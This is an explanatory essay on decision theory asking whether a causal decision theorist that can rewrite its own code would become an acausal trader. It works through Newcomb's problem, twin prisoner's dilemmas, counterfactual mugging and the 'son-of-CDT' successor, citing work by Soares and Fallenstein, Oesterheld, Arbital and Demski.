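# Would a causal decision theorist turn itself into an acausal trader?

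## Causal decision theory, acausal trade and the option of changing oneself

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the acts open to it. Nearly all decision theorists start from expected utility. For each act, the agent lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value (the "utility") of each outcome by its probability if the agent performs the act, and adds up the products. The best act is the one with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about what "if the agent performs the act" means. It can mean "given the news that the agent performs it" or "supposing the agent were to perform it", and in some cases the two readings lead to opposite choices.

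Causal decision theory (CDT) takes the second reading. A CDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and P(*a* □→ *o*) is the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent were to do *a*. The box-arrow marks a causal counterfactual. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains it with the claim that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. To judge that claim, one imagines the world exactly as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes the decision and nothing else about the past, and runs events forward from there. Most people doubt that a second gunman would have appeared. Yet the same people accept that if Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, because somebody certainly shot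 him.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same operation on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent cuts the arrows that run into its own act, sets the act directly, and recomputes whatever depends on the act through a chain of physical causes. Everything else keeps its earlier probability, which leads to most of the problems described below.

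Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the first reading. It uses the ordinary conditional probability P(*o* | *a*) instead of the counterfactual one, so an EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news, counting correlations as well as effects. The usual objection to EDT is the smoking lesion. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), a lesion makes people fond of smoking and, in 99% of those who have it, also causes a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless and is worth $1,000 to the agent, while not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Since refraining cannot remove a lesion, a CDT agent smokes. Most decision theorists side with the CDT agent here, though some defenders of EDT argue that an agent with enough self-knowledge would smoke on their theory too.

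Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of newer rules, of which timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are the best known. An LDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but nobody would imagine one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 while the other's answer stayed the same. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not run or predict the agent's algorithm, so an LDT agent smokes. Nobody has a satisfactory general method for working out what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give, and this is the family's weak point.

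### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for separating these theories, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor, often called Omega, forecasts the choice, puts the million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and leaves. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, such forecasts have been right 99% of the time.

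A CDT agent first asks what its act can change. The contents of the opaque box are not among those things, so the agent assigns some probability *p* to the box being full and uses the same *p* for both acts:

- Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p*.
- Taking both is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which comes to 1,000,000*p* + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*. In game theory, this means that taking both *dominates* taking one: it does better whatever the state of the rest of the world. The agent can recognize that the predictor has followed the same reasoning and that the box is almost certainly empty. It will still take both, because an empty box is no reason to give up $1,000.

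An EDT agent's probability of a full box depends on which act it is considering. That probability is 99% if it takes one box, for an expected $990,000, and 1% if it takes both, for an expected $11,000, so it takes one. An LDT agent gets the same two figures by supposing that its algorithm had a different output and that the forecast changed to match, so it also takes one box.

Philosophers have not settled on an answer to Newcomb's problem. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

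Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out, however, that a predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent, and that the agent should then perhaps give some probability to being that simulation. If a simulated agent takes one box, it causes the predictor to fill the box. If the simulation cares about the money that the real agent gets, then with these payoffs a CDT agent prefers one box as soon as its probability of being the simulation is slightly above 1 in 1,001. The usual statement of the problem leaves this possibility out and assumes the agent knows that it is the real one. The same assumption applies to the agents below.

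### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's predictor strikes many people as far-fetched. The second example needs only two agents who decide in the same way. Each must cooperate or defect, once, with no communication. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

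The agent knows that the other player is its twin, but it is in a separate room and nothing it does affects what the twin does. So a CDT agent again assigns a fixed probability *p*, this time to the twin cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*p*, and defecting has one of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so the agent defects. The twin does the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

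This is odd because two of the four cells in the table cannot occur. The players will make the same choice, so neither can get 3 or 0, yet the CDT agent uses both payoffs in its calculation. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares (2014) traces this to the way the agent constructs counterfactuals. The agent changes its own choice in the causal graph but holds the twin's fixed, because no arrow runs from one to the other, even though the two choices must be the same. Defenders of CDT accept this description but see no mistake in it. They think the agent would do better by defecting, whatever the twin is doing.

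The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* classifies the twin case as a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's act in the role of the prediction. A player's cooperation is evidence that the twin cooperates but does not cause the twin to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same four payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

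The twins need not be perfect copies. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent only 90% of the time. With the payoffs in the table, an EDT agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, and it prefers to cooperate as long as the probability of a match is above 75%. A CDT agent's comparison of the two options doesn't depend on that probability.

### A trade without contact

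Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot affect each other, in which each acts on its reasoning about what the other will do. Fox stresses in *Acausal Trade* that, unlike in ordinary commerce, the parties cannot talk, and neither can rely on reputation, retaliation or a court to keep the other honest. They may not even have direct evidence that the other exists. Instead, each expects the other to predict fairly accurately whether it will do its part, perhaps because the two think alike or because one can analyse or simulate the other. Fox answers the worry that either side could cheat at the last moment by arguing that a partner that predicts well enough will have predicted the cheating too.

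Two civilisations can benefit each other even if they are so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them, because each can promote the other's values in its own region. Suppose one cares above all about reducing suffering and the other about art, and each also cares about what happens in places it will never visit, much as people today can care about the suffering of strangers in the past. The first has already removed nearly all the suffering within its reach, so a little more effort there would achieve hardly anything, while the same effort spent on art would achieve a great deal by the other's standards. The second has likewise done nearly all it can for art but could still do a great deal to reduce suffering. If each can produce 100 units of value for the other by giving up 1 unit of its own, and both do so, each gains 99 units overall. This simplifies an example in Oesterheld's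 paper, where the agent chooses between 1 unit for its own values and 100 for those of agents elsewhere in the universe.

A CDT agent in charge of either civilisation turns the deal down. Let *p* be the probability that the other side gives. Giving is worth 100*p* − 1 and not giving is worth 100*p*. The agent's decision does not causally affect the other side's, so *p* is the same in both cases and giving is always worth 1 unit less. Even if each side could give the other a million units by giving up 1, the agent would still refuse, because giving would still leave it 1 unit worse off.

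An EDT agent gives if its own giving is evidence that raises the probability of the other's giving by more than one percentage point, because the expected gain then exceeds what it gives up. An LDT agent that believes both civilisations run the same decision algorithm sees a choice between 99 for each and 0 for each. Such correlations may not hold between real strangers. Oesterheld thinks they seldom matter much among people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. An agent has no such evidence about a civilisation beyond all contact, so its own choice may be more informative there.

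### Changing the agent instead of the act

So far the agent could choose only among the acts inside each problem, such as taking a box, cooperating or giving. Suppose it can also change itself. An agent self-modifies when it replaces the procedure it will use for later decisions, or builds a new agent to act in its place. Precommitment is a narrower form, in which the agent binds itself now to one later act that it would not otherwise choose when the time came. Both are acts with physical effects, so a CDT agent can evaluate them with the same formula it uses for any other act.

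Soares and Fallenstein give a simple case. A CDT agent learns that someone is about to copy it and that it will then play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it leaves itself as it is, the copy will also be a CDT agent, both will defect, and it will get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the new code, both will cooperate, and it will get 2. So the agent rewrites itself, on purely causal grounds. It still thinks defecting would be best once the two are in separate rooms, but a choice it makes before the copying affects what both players do.

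Such an agent still considers only effects and will pay to change itself when the change has good ones, so it is not turning into an evidential reasoner. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. The first is to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and it takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast. The agent accepts eagerly, because with a 99% reliable predictor the commitment raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. The second is to not smoke in the lesion case. The agent refuses, because no commitment will change its chance of having the lesion. An EDT agent would have given up smoking in that case without any commitment.

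A causal decision theorist can hold all of this without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a view on which it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box when the time comes. Philosophers dispute whether a theory can be the right theory of rational choice if its own followers would pay to abandon it.

An agent that turns down the 100-for-1 deal today might, then, choose to become one that accepts such deals. But in the cases where a CDT agent clearly gains by changing itself, it does so before the copy is made or the predictor makes its forecast. The agent cannot influence the distant civilisation in this way, because no signal from the agent will ever reach it. How much acausal trade a causal reasoner would commit to therefore depends on exactly which decision procedure it would choose to adopt, which decision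 theorists usually call "son-of-CDT".

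## The successor that a causal reasoner would choose

When a CDT agent considers rewriting its own code, it compares the physical consequences of running the new code with those of keeping the old. The best new code depends on when the agent does the rewriting.

### One agent with two chances to change

A CDT agent that expects someone to copy it will rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying happens. Soares and Fallenstein extend this case by giving the agent another chance afterwards:

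- At t=1 the agent can rewrite itself.
- At t=2 someone copies it.
- At t=3 each of the two agents can rewrite itself.
- At t=4 the two play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other.

The payoffs are the same as in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

At t=1 there is one agent and one piece of code. Whatever the agent writes at t=1 gets copied into both players, so the rewrite is a common cause of both moves at t=4. When the agent works out the effects of rewriting itself, it therefore finds that the two moves change together. Adding an instruction to cooperate raises its payoff from 1 to 2, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of payoff for the opportunity.

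Now suppose that the agent misses this chance, perhaps because nobody warned it about the game. At t=3 it can make the same change to its code, but the change no longer carries over to the other player. The calculation is now the same as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, except that the agent is choosing a procedure instead of a move. However likely the other player is to rewrite itself, staying a defector is better by 1. The agent declines the change and would give up as much as 1 unit to stop anyone from forcing the change on it. The other player also declines, so both defect and get 1.

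The ability to self-modify does not help at that point, because the agent cannot control the other player's self-modification, just as it cannot control that player's move.

The agent wants the same things at both times, and Soares and Fallenstein attribute the change to its counterfactuals. At t=1 the agent considers what would happen if things, including the copy's behaviour, went differently from t=1 onwards. At t=3 it considers what would happen if things went differently from t=3 onwards, and by then the copy's behaviour is fixed. The agent at t=1 can foresee that its later self will reason this way and make a choice that is bad by the agent's standards at t=1. It therefore has a causal reason to stop its later self from using CDT. Soares and Fallenstein therefore call CDT "not self-recommending", a term they borrow from the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham.

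An agent that cares only about its own payoff writes cooperative code at t=1 only because both players will run the same instructions in indistinguishable circumstances. If the code could check which player was the original, an agent that cared only about the original's payoff would write "defect if you are the original, cooperate if you are the copy" and collect the lone defector's 3. An agent that cared equally about both players would still choose mutual cooperation, because two cooperators get 4 in total, while a defector and a cooperator get 3.

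### Twenty copies and a book on self-hypnosis

Oesterheld gives a version with more players and more money. He starts from a donation game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people each send in a "C" or a "D" without communicating. A "C" adds $2 to each of the other 19 players' payoffs, and a "D" adds $5 to the sender's own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending a "D".

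In the version with copies, Omega tells the agent one morning that it will play this game the next day for a thousand times the usual stakes. The other 19 players will be atom-by-atom copies, which Omega will make that night. Omega also leaves behind a short book on how to commit oneself to any action by self-hypnosis. The possible results for the agent include these:

| | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|
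| All 20 cooperate | 19 × $2,000 = $38,000 |
| All 20 defect | $5,000 |
| Agent defects, 19 copies cooperate | $43,000 |
| Agent cooperates, 19 copies defect | $0 |

A CDT agent that does not care how much money its copies get can predict that, if it spends the day as usual, twenty CDT agents will wake up, each will calculate that a "D" is worth $5,000 more than a "C", and each will go home with $5,000. If it reads the book and hypnotises itself into cooperating, the copies will wake up already hypnotised and everyone will get $38,000. The book is therefore worth $33,000 to the agent on the day before the game. By the next morning, the agent would pay up to $5,000 to avoid the book's effects, because hypnosis would then change only its own letter.

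The agent's gain depends on the number of players. With four players, universal cooperation pays each of them $6,000, which is still more than $5,000. With three, it pays each only $4,000, so the agent would leave the book unopened and let everyone defect.

Causal decision theorists accept the reasoning on the first day. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before Newcomb's predictor makes the forecast should do so. By committing he means what some philosophers call "binding", which effectively turns one's future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. But such an automaton is no use in any problem its maker did not have in mind.

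### From single commitments to a policy

An agent with a long future may meet many predictors and copies, in games whose rules it cannot guess in advance. Oesterheld points out that it can make one general change instead of trying to bind itself separately for each predictor or copy. At time *t* it adopts the rule "in any later situation, do what I would have committed myself at *t* to doing in that situation". Soares and Fallenstein give essentially the same rule: from *t* onwards, choose the act that would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at *t*.

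This rule is at least as good, by the agent's own standards at *t*, as any list of separate commitments. In a situation the agent foresaw, the rule leads to the same act as the best tailor-made commitment. In a situation it did not foresee, its later self works out which commitment it would have made if it had thought of the case. To do this, the later self needs an accurate record of what the agent believed and wanted at *t*, and enough computing power to redo the calculation.

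The rule is easier to handle as a choice among policies. A policy *π* is a complete set of instructions, which assigns an act *π*(*s*) to every situation *s* that the agent might find itself in. A situation here includes everything the agent has observed by then. At time *t* the CDT agent treats the adoption of a policy as a single physical act and gives each policy the value

V(*π*) = Σ Pₜ(adopt *π* at *t* □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

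where Pₜ stands for the agent's probabilities at *t*, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* as before. Let *π\** be the policy with the highest value. In any later situation *s*, the successor performs *π\**(*s*).

An unmodified CDT agent that reaches situation *s* updates its probabilities on everything it has learned since *t*, then evaluates each available act by what would follow from performing it now. The successor instead keeps its probabilities from *t* and evaluates each act by what would have followed from adopting, at *t*, a policy that assigns that act to *s*.

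In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor examines the agent after *t*, adopting a policy of taking one box has the same effect as the binding commitment that a CDT agent willingly accepts. The successor therefore takes one box and leaves $1,000 behind, even though the contents of the opaque box are fixed by the time it chooses. If the predictor based its forecast on information it gathered before *t*, adopting a policy cannot change the forecast, so the successor takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than it would by taking one.

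In the four-step copying case, the formula selects cooperation when *t* is 1 and defection when *t* is 3. So "son-of-CDT" strictly names a family of procedures, one for each possible time of adoption. Two CDT agents with identical goals can have successors that behave differently only because one agent got access to its own code an hour earlier.

Arbital's formulation of functional decision theory has nearly the same form. An agent that follows it also picks a whole policy and then looks up the act for its present observations. When the CDT agent evaluates a policy, it supposes a physical event, the adoption of the policy at *t*, and traces the effects of that event. The functional decision theorist instead supposes a logical fact, that its algorithm outputs this policy. Because logical facts have no dates, this supposition can bear on a copy or a forecast from any time, while adopting a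 policy at *t* can bear only on what the adoption causally affects.

The policy formula assumes that other agents respond to what the successor does, not how it chooses. This need not be true. Arbital describes a being, Upsilon, that fills the opaque box only for agents who take one box because "one-boxing" comes before "two-boxing" in the alphabet. A CDT agent that expected to meet Upsilon would have a causal reason to become an alphabetical chooser, at least for that occasion. To cover such cases, the agent would have to compare whole programs instead of policies, and if the other agents were strange enough, the best program could be almost anything. The usual analysis of the successor leaves out these cases.

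### Writing the code of another agent

The formula also applies when the new policy runs in a different body. A CDT agent that builds a robot to play for it chooses the robot's policy by its effects, just as it would choose its own. Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives the example of a CDT agent that writes the code for a new agent it expects to face Newcomb's problem. It writes an agent that takes one box when Omega has examined that new agent. The CDT agent would take both boxes if it faced them itself, but it writes the code before the examination, so it can affect what Omega finds.

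Human programmers who reason causally face the same choice. If they write an agent's code before someone makes a perfect copy for it to play against, Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should not follow CDT, because two CDT agents would both defect. If the programmers can edit only one of the two agents after the copying, CDT correctly recommends making that agent defect. The best edit depends on whether it is made before or after the copying, regardless of whether the agent or someone else makes it.

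According to Arbital, any agents that a successor goes on to build will all treat the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote code as special. This follows from the formula if the policy is complete, because the policy then covers the situation "I am about to build another agent", and the agent at *t* would want its successor to build agents that continue the policy. The successor does not want to replace itself, unlike a CDT agent, which wants to replace CDT as soon as it expects a suitable predictor or copy.

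### Paying after losing the toss

The successor evaluates policies with probabilities from time *t*, even when it later knows that some of them are out of date. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Oesterheld also uses, illustrates this most clearly. Omega tells the agent that it will toss a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega will ask the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega will give the agent $10,000, provided Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

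An unmodified CDT agent keeps its $100. Paying would have no good effects, because the $10,000 was only ever available if the coin landed heads. Before the toss, however, the agent can compare two policies. A policy of refusing brings in nothing. If Omega predicts perfectly and will model the agent after it has adopted its policy, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

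A CDT agent that can choose a policy at this point chooses to pay, so its successor hands over the $100 if the coin lands tails. The successor knows how the coin landed and expects nothing in return. It uses the result only to identify which situation it is in, then does what the policy prescribes for that situation. Decision theorists call a procedure *updateless* if it learns certain facts but still follows the plan that looked best beforehand.

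Omega only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If its predictions are right with probability *r*, a policy of paying is worth 5,000*r* − 50 dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*) dollars, so paying is the better policy when *r* exceeds 50.5%.

Omega may instead have formed its model of the agent before *t*. The agent then assigns a fixed probability *q* to the model being of a payer. A policy of paying is worth 5,000*q* − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000*q* dollars, so refusing is better by $50 for every value of *q*. The successor therefore refuses. Oesterheld agrees that a CDT agent would commit to paying only if Omega's model is of a future version of the agent, but he thinks an agent should commit whenever it does not yet know the result of the toss, even if the model is of a past version.

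Oesterheld notes that in some versions the coin has already landed when Omega appears, and that committing to pay still makes sense as long as the agent does not know the result. This also holds for a CDT agent, provided that Omega has not yet modeled it. But if the agent already knows at *t* that the coin landed tails, it assigns heads a probability of zero, and a policy of paying in this game is worth −$100. So the successor sets aside only what it learns after *t*. It always uses everything it knew at *t*, while a more thoroughly updateless agent would set aside some of that as well.

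The formula that makes the successor pay in counterfactual mugging also makes it resist some threats. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code. He has a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day, and he will deploy it only if he is sure that the agent will pay. A CDT agent that finds the virus already deployed pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. If the agent can choose a policy before the blackmailer gets its code, it chooses to refuse, and the blackmailer reads the new code and does not deploy the virus. In a sense, Soares and Fallenstein write, an agent with this policy acts as if it could not tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. The successor is still vulnerable to "retro blackmail",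 their name for the case in which the blackmailer uses the agent's original code.

Being updateless also helps among copies. In another of Oesterheld's variations on the donation game, a postal worker who forecasts the players almost perfectly tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player who had planned to cooperate because the others think alike no longer has a reason to. But if the players are copies and their common ancestor chose a policy the day before, it would have told them to cooperate whatever they heard about the others. An accurate forecaster would then have no defection to predict. If the policy were instead to defect when told that the others will, the postal worker could tell every player that everyone will defect and be right, and each would get $5,000 instead of $38,000.

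The successor may have to set aside mathematical facts as well. Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, imagines Sandy, who bets with Omega on distant digits of pi that neither of them can yet compute. Omega cannot make Sandy pay if she loses, so it offers a bet only if it predicts that she would pay. Suppose that Sandy is updateless about coin tosses but not about mathematics. If she loses, then once someone has computed the digit, she can rule out having won as logically impossible. Paying now looks like a pure loss, so she would refuse. Omega predicts this and never offers her a bet. Demski concludes that she would want to freeze her mathematical uncertainty too. He suggests treating each newly established logical fact as another observation that the policy takes as input.

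Demski grants that he has not specified Sandy's procedure very well, and that Omega's way of judging what Sandy would do may be deciding the question for her. He responds with a more general argument about consistency over time, that any change in how Sandy estimates a policy's value can lead her to abandon a plan she earlier thought best. This is a good reason for Pₜ to cover what the agent had not yet worked out at *t* as well as what it had not yet seen. But it gives a CDT agent no reason to care about predictions made before it changed itself, since for such an agent the point of becoming trustworthy is to affect the bets Omega offers later.

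### Where the idea and the name come from

The distinction between early and late commitments is older than the idea of a successor. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into the stages before and after the predictor gains the information it will use. He recommends committing to one box in the early stage, when the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and taking both boxes in the later stage. Soares and Fallenstein credit him with explaining why a CDT agent would pay for the opportunity to precommit. His advice already includes the time limit, but it covers only one problem and one commitment.

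Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, applied the point to machines. He argued that an AI that takes both boxes will rewrite itself to take one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem, since an agent with access to its own source code can easily precommit. He added that an agent that expects some Newcomb-like problem, without knowing its exact form, would have to give itself a disposition that does well on such problems in general. He said that he had worked out a theory of that disposition, but he did not present it there.

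Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) claims that a causal decision-maker that can imitate a timeless one will do so "on a large class of problems". People have often remembered this as a stronger claim. Demski, for instance, omits the qualification and summarises the paper as arguing that CDT agents who considered problems such as Newcomb's, and who could turn themselves into timeless decision theorists, would do so. The original wording is compatible with the restricted result in Soares and Fallenstein (2014), although it does not define the class by when the problems begin. On their account, an agent that rewrites itself at *t* will do well in all Newcomb-like problems that begin after *t* but will go on doing badly in those that began earlier. Soares's *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, from the same year, claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use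 CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. That is true of an agent that expects to meet predictors or copies, but an agent can stop using CDT without becoming a timeless decision theorist.

Oesterheld cites Meacham, Yudkowsky, and Soares and Fallenstein for the general rule. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) responds to three philosophers, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had described agents that follow standard decision theory into disaster because they cannot bind themselves. They held that this did not count against the theory if it led to disaster only for agents who lack that power. Meacham argues that this defence fails, so he asks how to judge a decision rule whose followers would benefit from binding. Soares and Fallenstein also credit him with a decision procedure similar to the updateless one that Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had proposed in 2009. The more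 basic idea of choosing by global policy goes back at least to 1994, when the philosopher David Gauthier advocated it.

Soares and Fallenstein state the rule but don't name the resulting procedure. Arbital's introduction to logical decision theory uses "Son-of-CDT" for whatever algorithm a CDT agent would modify itself to use. For an agent that gains access to its own code at 7am, the introduction summarizes this algorithm as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am".

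The derivation has remained informal. None of these works proves that the policy formula picks out a unique best successor, or that a realistic agent could do the calculation. Mathematical work on the related question of which agents would keep their own decision procedure is at an early stage. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic "tiling" results for several versions of updateless decision theory, where a property tiles if it persists when an agent modifies itself.

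Arbital describes the successor's limit in two ways. The 7am formula classifies correlations by time, while *Son of CDT* classifies them by causation, saying that the successor acts as if it controls the things that correlate logically with its acts and are also causally downstream of its creation. The two descriptions agree about a copy made at noon from the rewritten code, but they can disagree about a forecast made at noon from a scan taken at dawn.

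## What exactly divides the correlations it heeds from those it ignores

Arbital explains the cut-off with an agent that starts out using CDT, gains the power to rewrite its own code at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem at 9am. If Omega bases its forecast on an 8am scan of the agent's brain, the agent writes code that takes one box. If the scan was at 6am, the agent treats the forecast as fixed and writes code that takes both.

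Omega forecasts equally well in both cases. From the 6am scan, it can work out that the agent will get access to its own code at 7am, and then what the agent will write and what the new code will do at 9am. If Omega never errs, the agent it scanned at 8am leaves with $1,000,000 and the agent it scanned at 6am leaves with $1,000, because Omega foresaw that the latter would take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. The agent scanned at 6am can predict this at 7am but still writes the same code, because it expects the opaque box to be empty whatever it writes, and taking both boxes still gets it $1,000.

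In a prisoner's dilemma, the successor likewise cooperates with a clone made at 8am and defects against one made at 6am. The 6am clone also gains access to its own code at 7am and, being a CDT agent with the same goals, writes the same program. At 9am the two agents are running identical code and both know it, but they defect and get 1 each instead of 2, because neither agent's rewriting at 7am affected the other's. So two identical programs may cooperate or defect depending on how they came to be identical.

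### Causes and clocks

At 7am, a CDT agent considers what would follow from adopting each policy. It takes another agent's decision into account only if that decision depends on which policy the CDT agent adopts, so the times in this example don't matter in themselves.

Soares and Fallenstein also use time as a stand-in for this dependence when they sort problems by when they began, though they place the earlier ones in the agent's causal past. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which applies the two theories to agents that make a series of choices, includes a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can sign a contract to take one box. A causal agent signs only if the prediction has not yet been made. The paper's reason is that only then could her signature affect what the predictor does.

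The signature matters because it is a physical event that a predictor can respond to. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* also proves that, in its framework, a causal agent gets the same values whether it supposes it sets only its next action or its whole future policy. The agent therefore gains nothing by planning ahead privately. The successor does better than its parent because the rewriting changes something that other agents can copy or examine.

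An agent may rewrite itself after Omega gathers its evidence but before Omega makes its prediction. Suppose Omega scans the agent at 6am, the agent rewrites itself at 7am, and Omega makes its forecast at 9am using only the 6am scan. By the causal calculation, the successor should take both boxes, because the policy adopted at 7am has no effect on the forecast. A rule based on the time of the prediction, rather than the time of the evidence, would have it take one box.

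An event can also come after the change without the change being able to affect it. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Earth at 7:00. At 7:02 an engineer on Mars, who has never heard of the agent, finishes a program that happens to decide exactly as the successor does. The program immediately makes its move in a prisoner's dilemma against the successor. The correlation between the two began after the rewriting, but no influence from the rewriting could have reached Mars by then, so the successor defects. The same applies to a civilisation so distant that no signal from the agent ever reaches it.

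A CDT agent can respond differently to two predictions based on the same knowledge if its rewriting causally affects only one of them. Suppose a researcher copied the agent's code at 6:59am and can work out from the copy everything the agent will do, including how it will rewrite itself at 7am. At 9am she decides whether to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she reads the agent's new code and acts on what she finds, the successor takes one box. If she instead derives the same new code from her old copy and acts on that, the successor takes both, even though she has the same information and decides at the same time. Had the agent written different code at 7am, she would have read different code, but her old copy would have been the same. The CDT agent therefore holds the copy and everything derived from it fixed, just as it holds a twin's move fixed. A logical decision theorist would object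 that a correct derivation could not have stayed the same if the code it describes had come out differently.

Suppose the researcher derives the new code and then checks her answer against the agent. If a mismatch would make her change her mind about the money, her decision depends on the rewriting and the successor takes one box, even if she never finds one. If she has already sealed the box and checks only out of curiosity, the successor takes both boxes.

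### Where the two wordings part

Arbital's 7am formula, which sorts correlations by when they formed, sometimes gives a different answer from the rule of acting on the causal calculation made at 7am. The program on Mars is one counterexample. For a more ordinary one, suppose that the agent and a friend attend the same seminar on voting at noon, and it changes their views so thoroughly that from then on they always make the same choice about whether to vote. The correlation formed after 7am, so the formula implies that the agent should choose as if it were deciding for both of them. But the policy the agent adopted at 7am already covers what to do after such a seminar, and a different policy would not have changed the friend's choice. By the causal calculation, the agent should ignore the correlation unless its own rewriting somehow influenced the friend.

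Arbital's other description, in *Son of CDT*, handles both examples correctly, because under it the successor cares only about things causally downstream of its creation. The 7am formula is a good summary when the correlation arises because someone copies or examines the changed agent, as in the cases Arbital uses to illustrate it. Where the two descriptions disagree, the causal one should take precedence, because the successor is by definition whatever a CDT agent would choose to become, and a CDT agent chooses by causal effects.

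However, the causal rule is also unclear, because applying it requires deciding what counts as the event of adopting a policy. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT needs a causal graph in which the agent's act is a single node, and that such a graph is hard to draw when, for example, an agent spreads itself across several machines. Suppose an agent runs on two machines and both switch to new code at 7am. If the graph has one node for the rewriting, the later behaviour of both machines depends on it, and they cooperate with each other. If each machine has its own node, they are in the same position as the agent and its 6am clone, and they defect. It seems reasonable to use one node if a single process wrote the code and sent it to both machines, and two if each machine worked it out separately. But a real system might do some of each, and CDT has no rule for drawing the graph.

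Simulation causes a similar problem, because a predictor with a 6am scan might make its forecast by running the scanned agent forward. The simulated agent rewrites itself at a simulated 7am, and this does cause the forecast. So the proposal Cooper and colleagues examine, that a CDT agent should give some probability to being the simulation, also applies to the choice of a successor. On this approach, the agent can influence either the prediction or the real choice of boxes, but never both. If it cares about the real agent's money in either case, the threshold is the same as in the ordinary problem. It writes code that takes one box even for scans made before the rewrite if its probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

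Cooper and colleagues also raise the possibility that an agent should identify with a prediction that is certain to match its act, even if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. An agent that accepted this would treat a perfect forecast from an old scan much as it treats one from a new scan. So the successor ignores old scans only if its parent was confident at 7am that it was the real agent and not part of somebody's forecast.

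Soares and Fallenstein assume that kind of confidence in their discussion of retro blackmail, where the blackmailer works from the agent's original code. The CDT agent regards the "instance" of itself in the blackmailer's reasoning as a separate agent whose choice it cannot affect. If that instance rewrites itself to refuse, the blackmailer stays away whatever the real agent does. If it doesn't, the blackmailer will make the demand, and an agent that has made itself unable to pay will lose more to the virus than paying would have cost, so the agent leaves itself able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein note that, depending on how one constructs the graph, the agent could be certain that the instance will not rewrite itself. It would then pay $49 million to stop anyone from rewriting it to refuse, since that change would cost it $50 million.

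### When the agent cannot date the scan

So far the successor has known how old the predictor's evidence was, but in practice it may have to guess. The policy formula also covers this case. The arithmetic below is an illustration and does not come from the literature.

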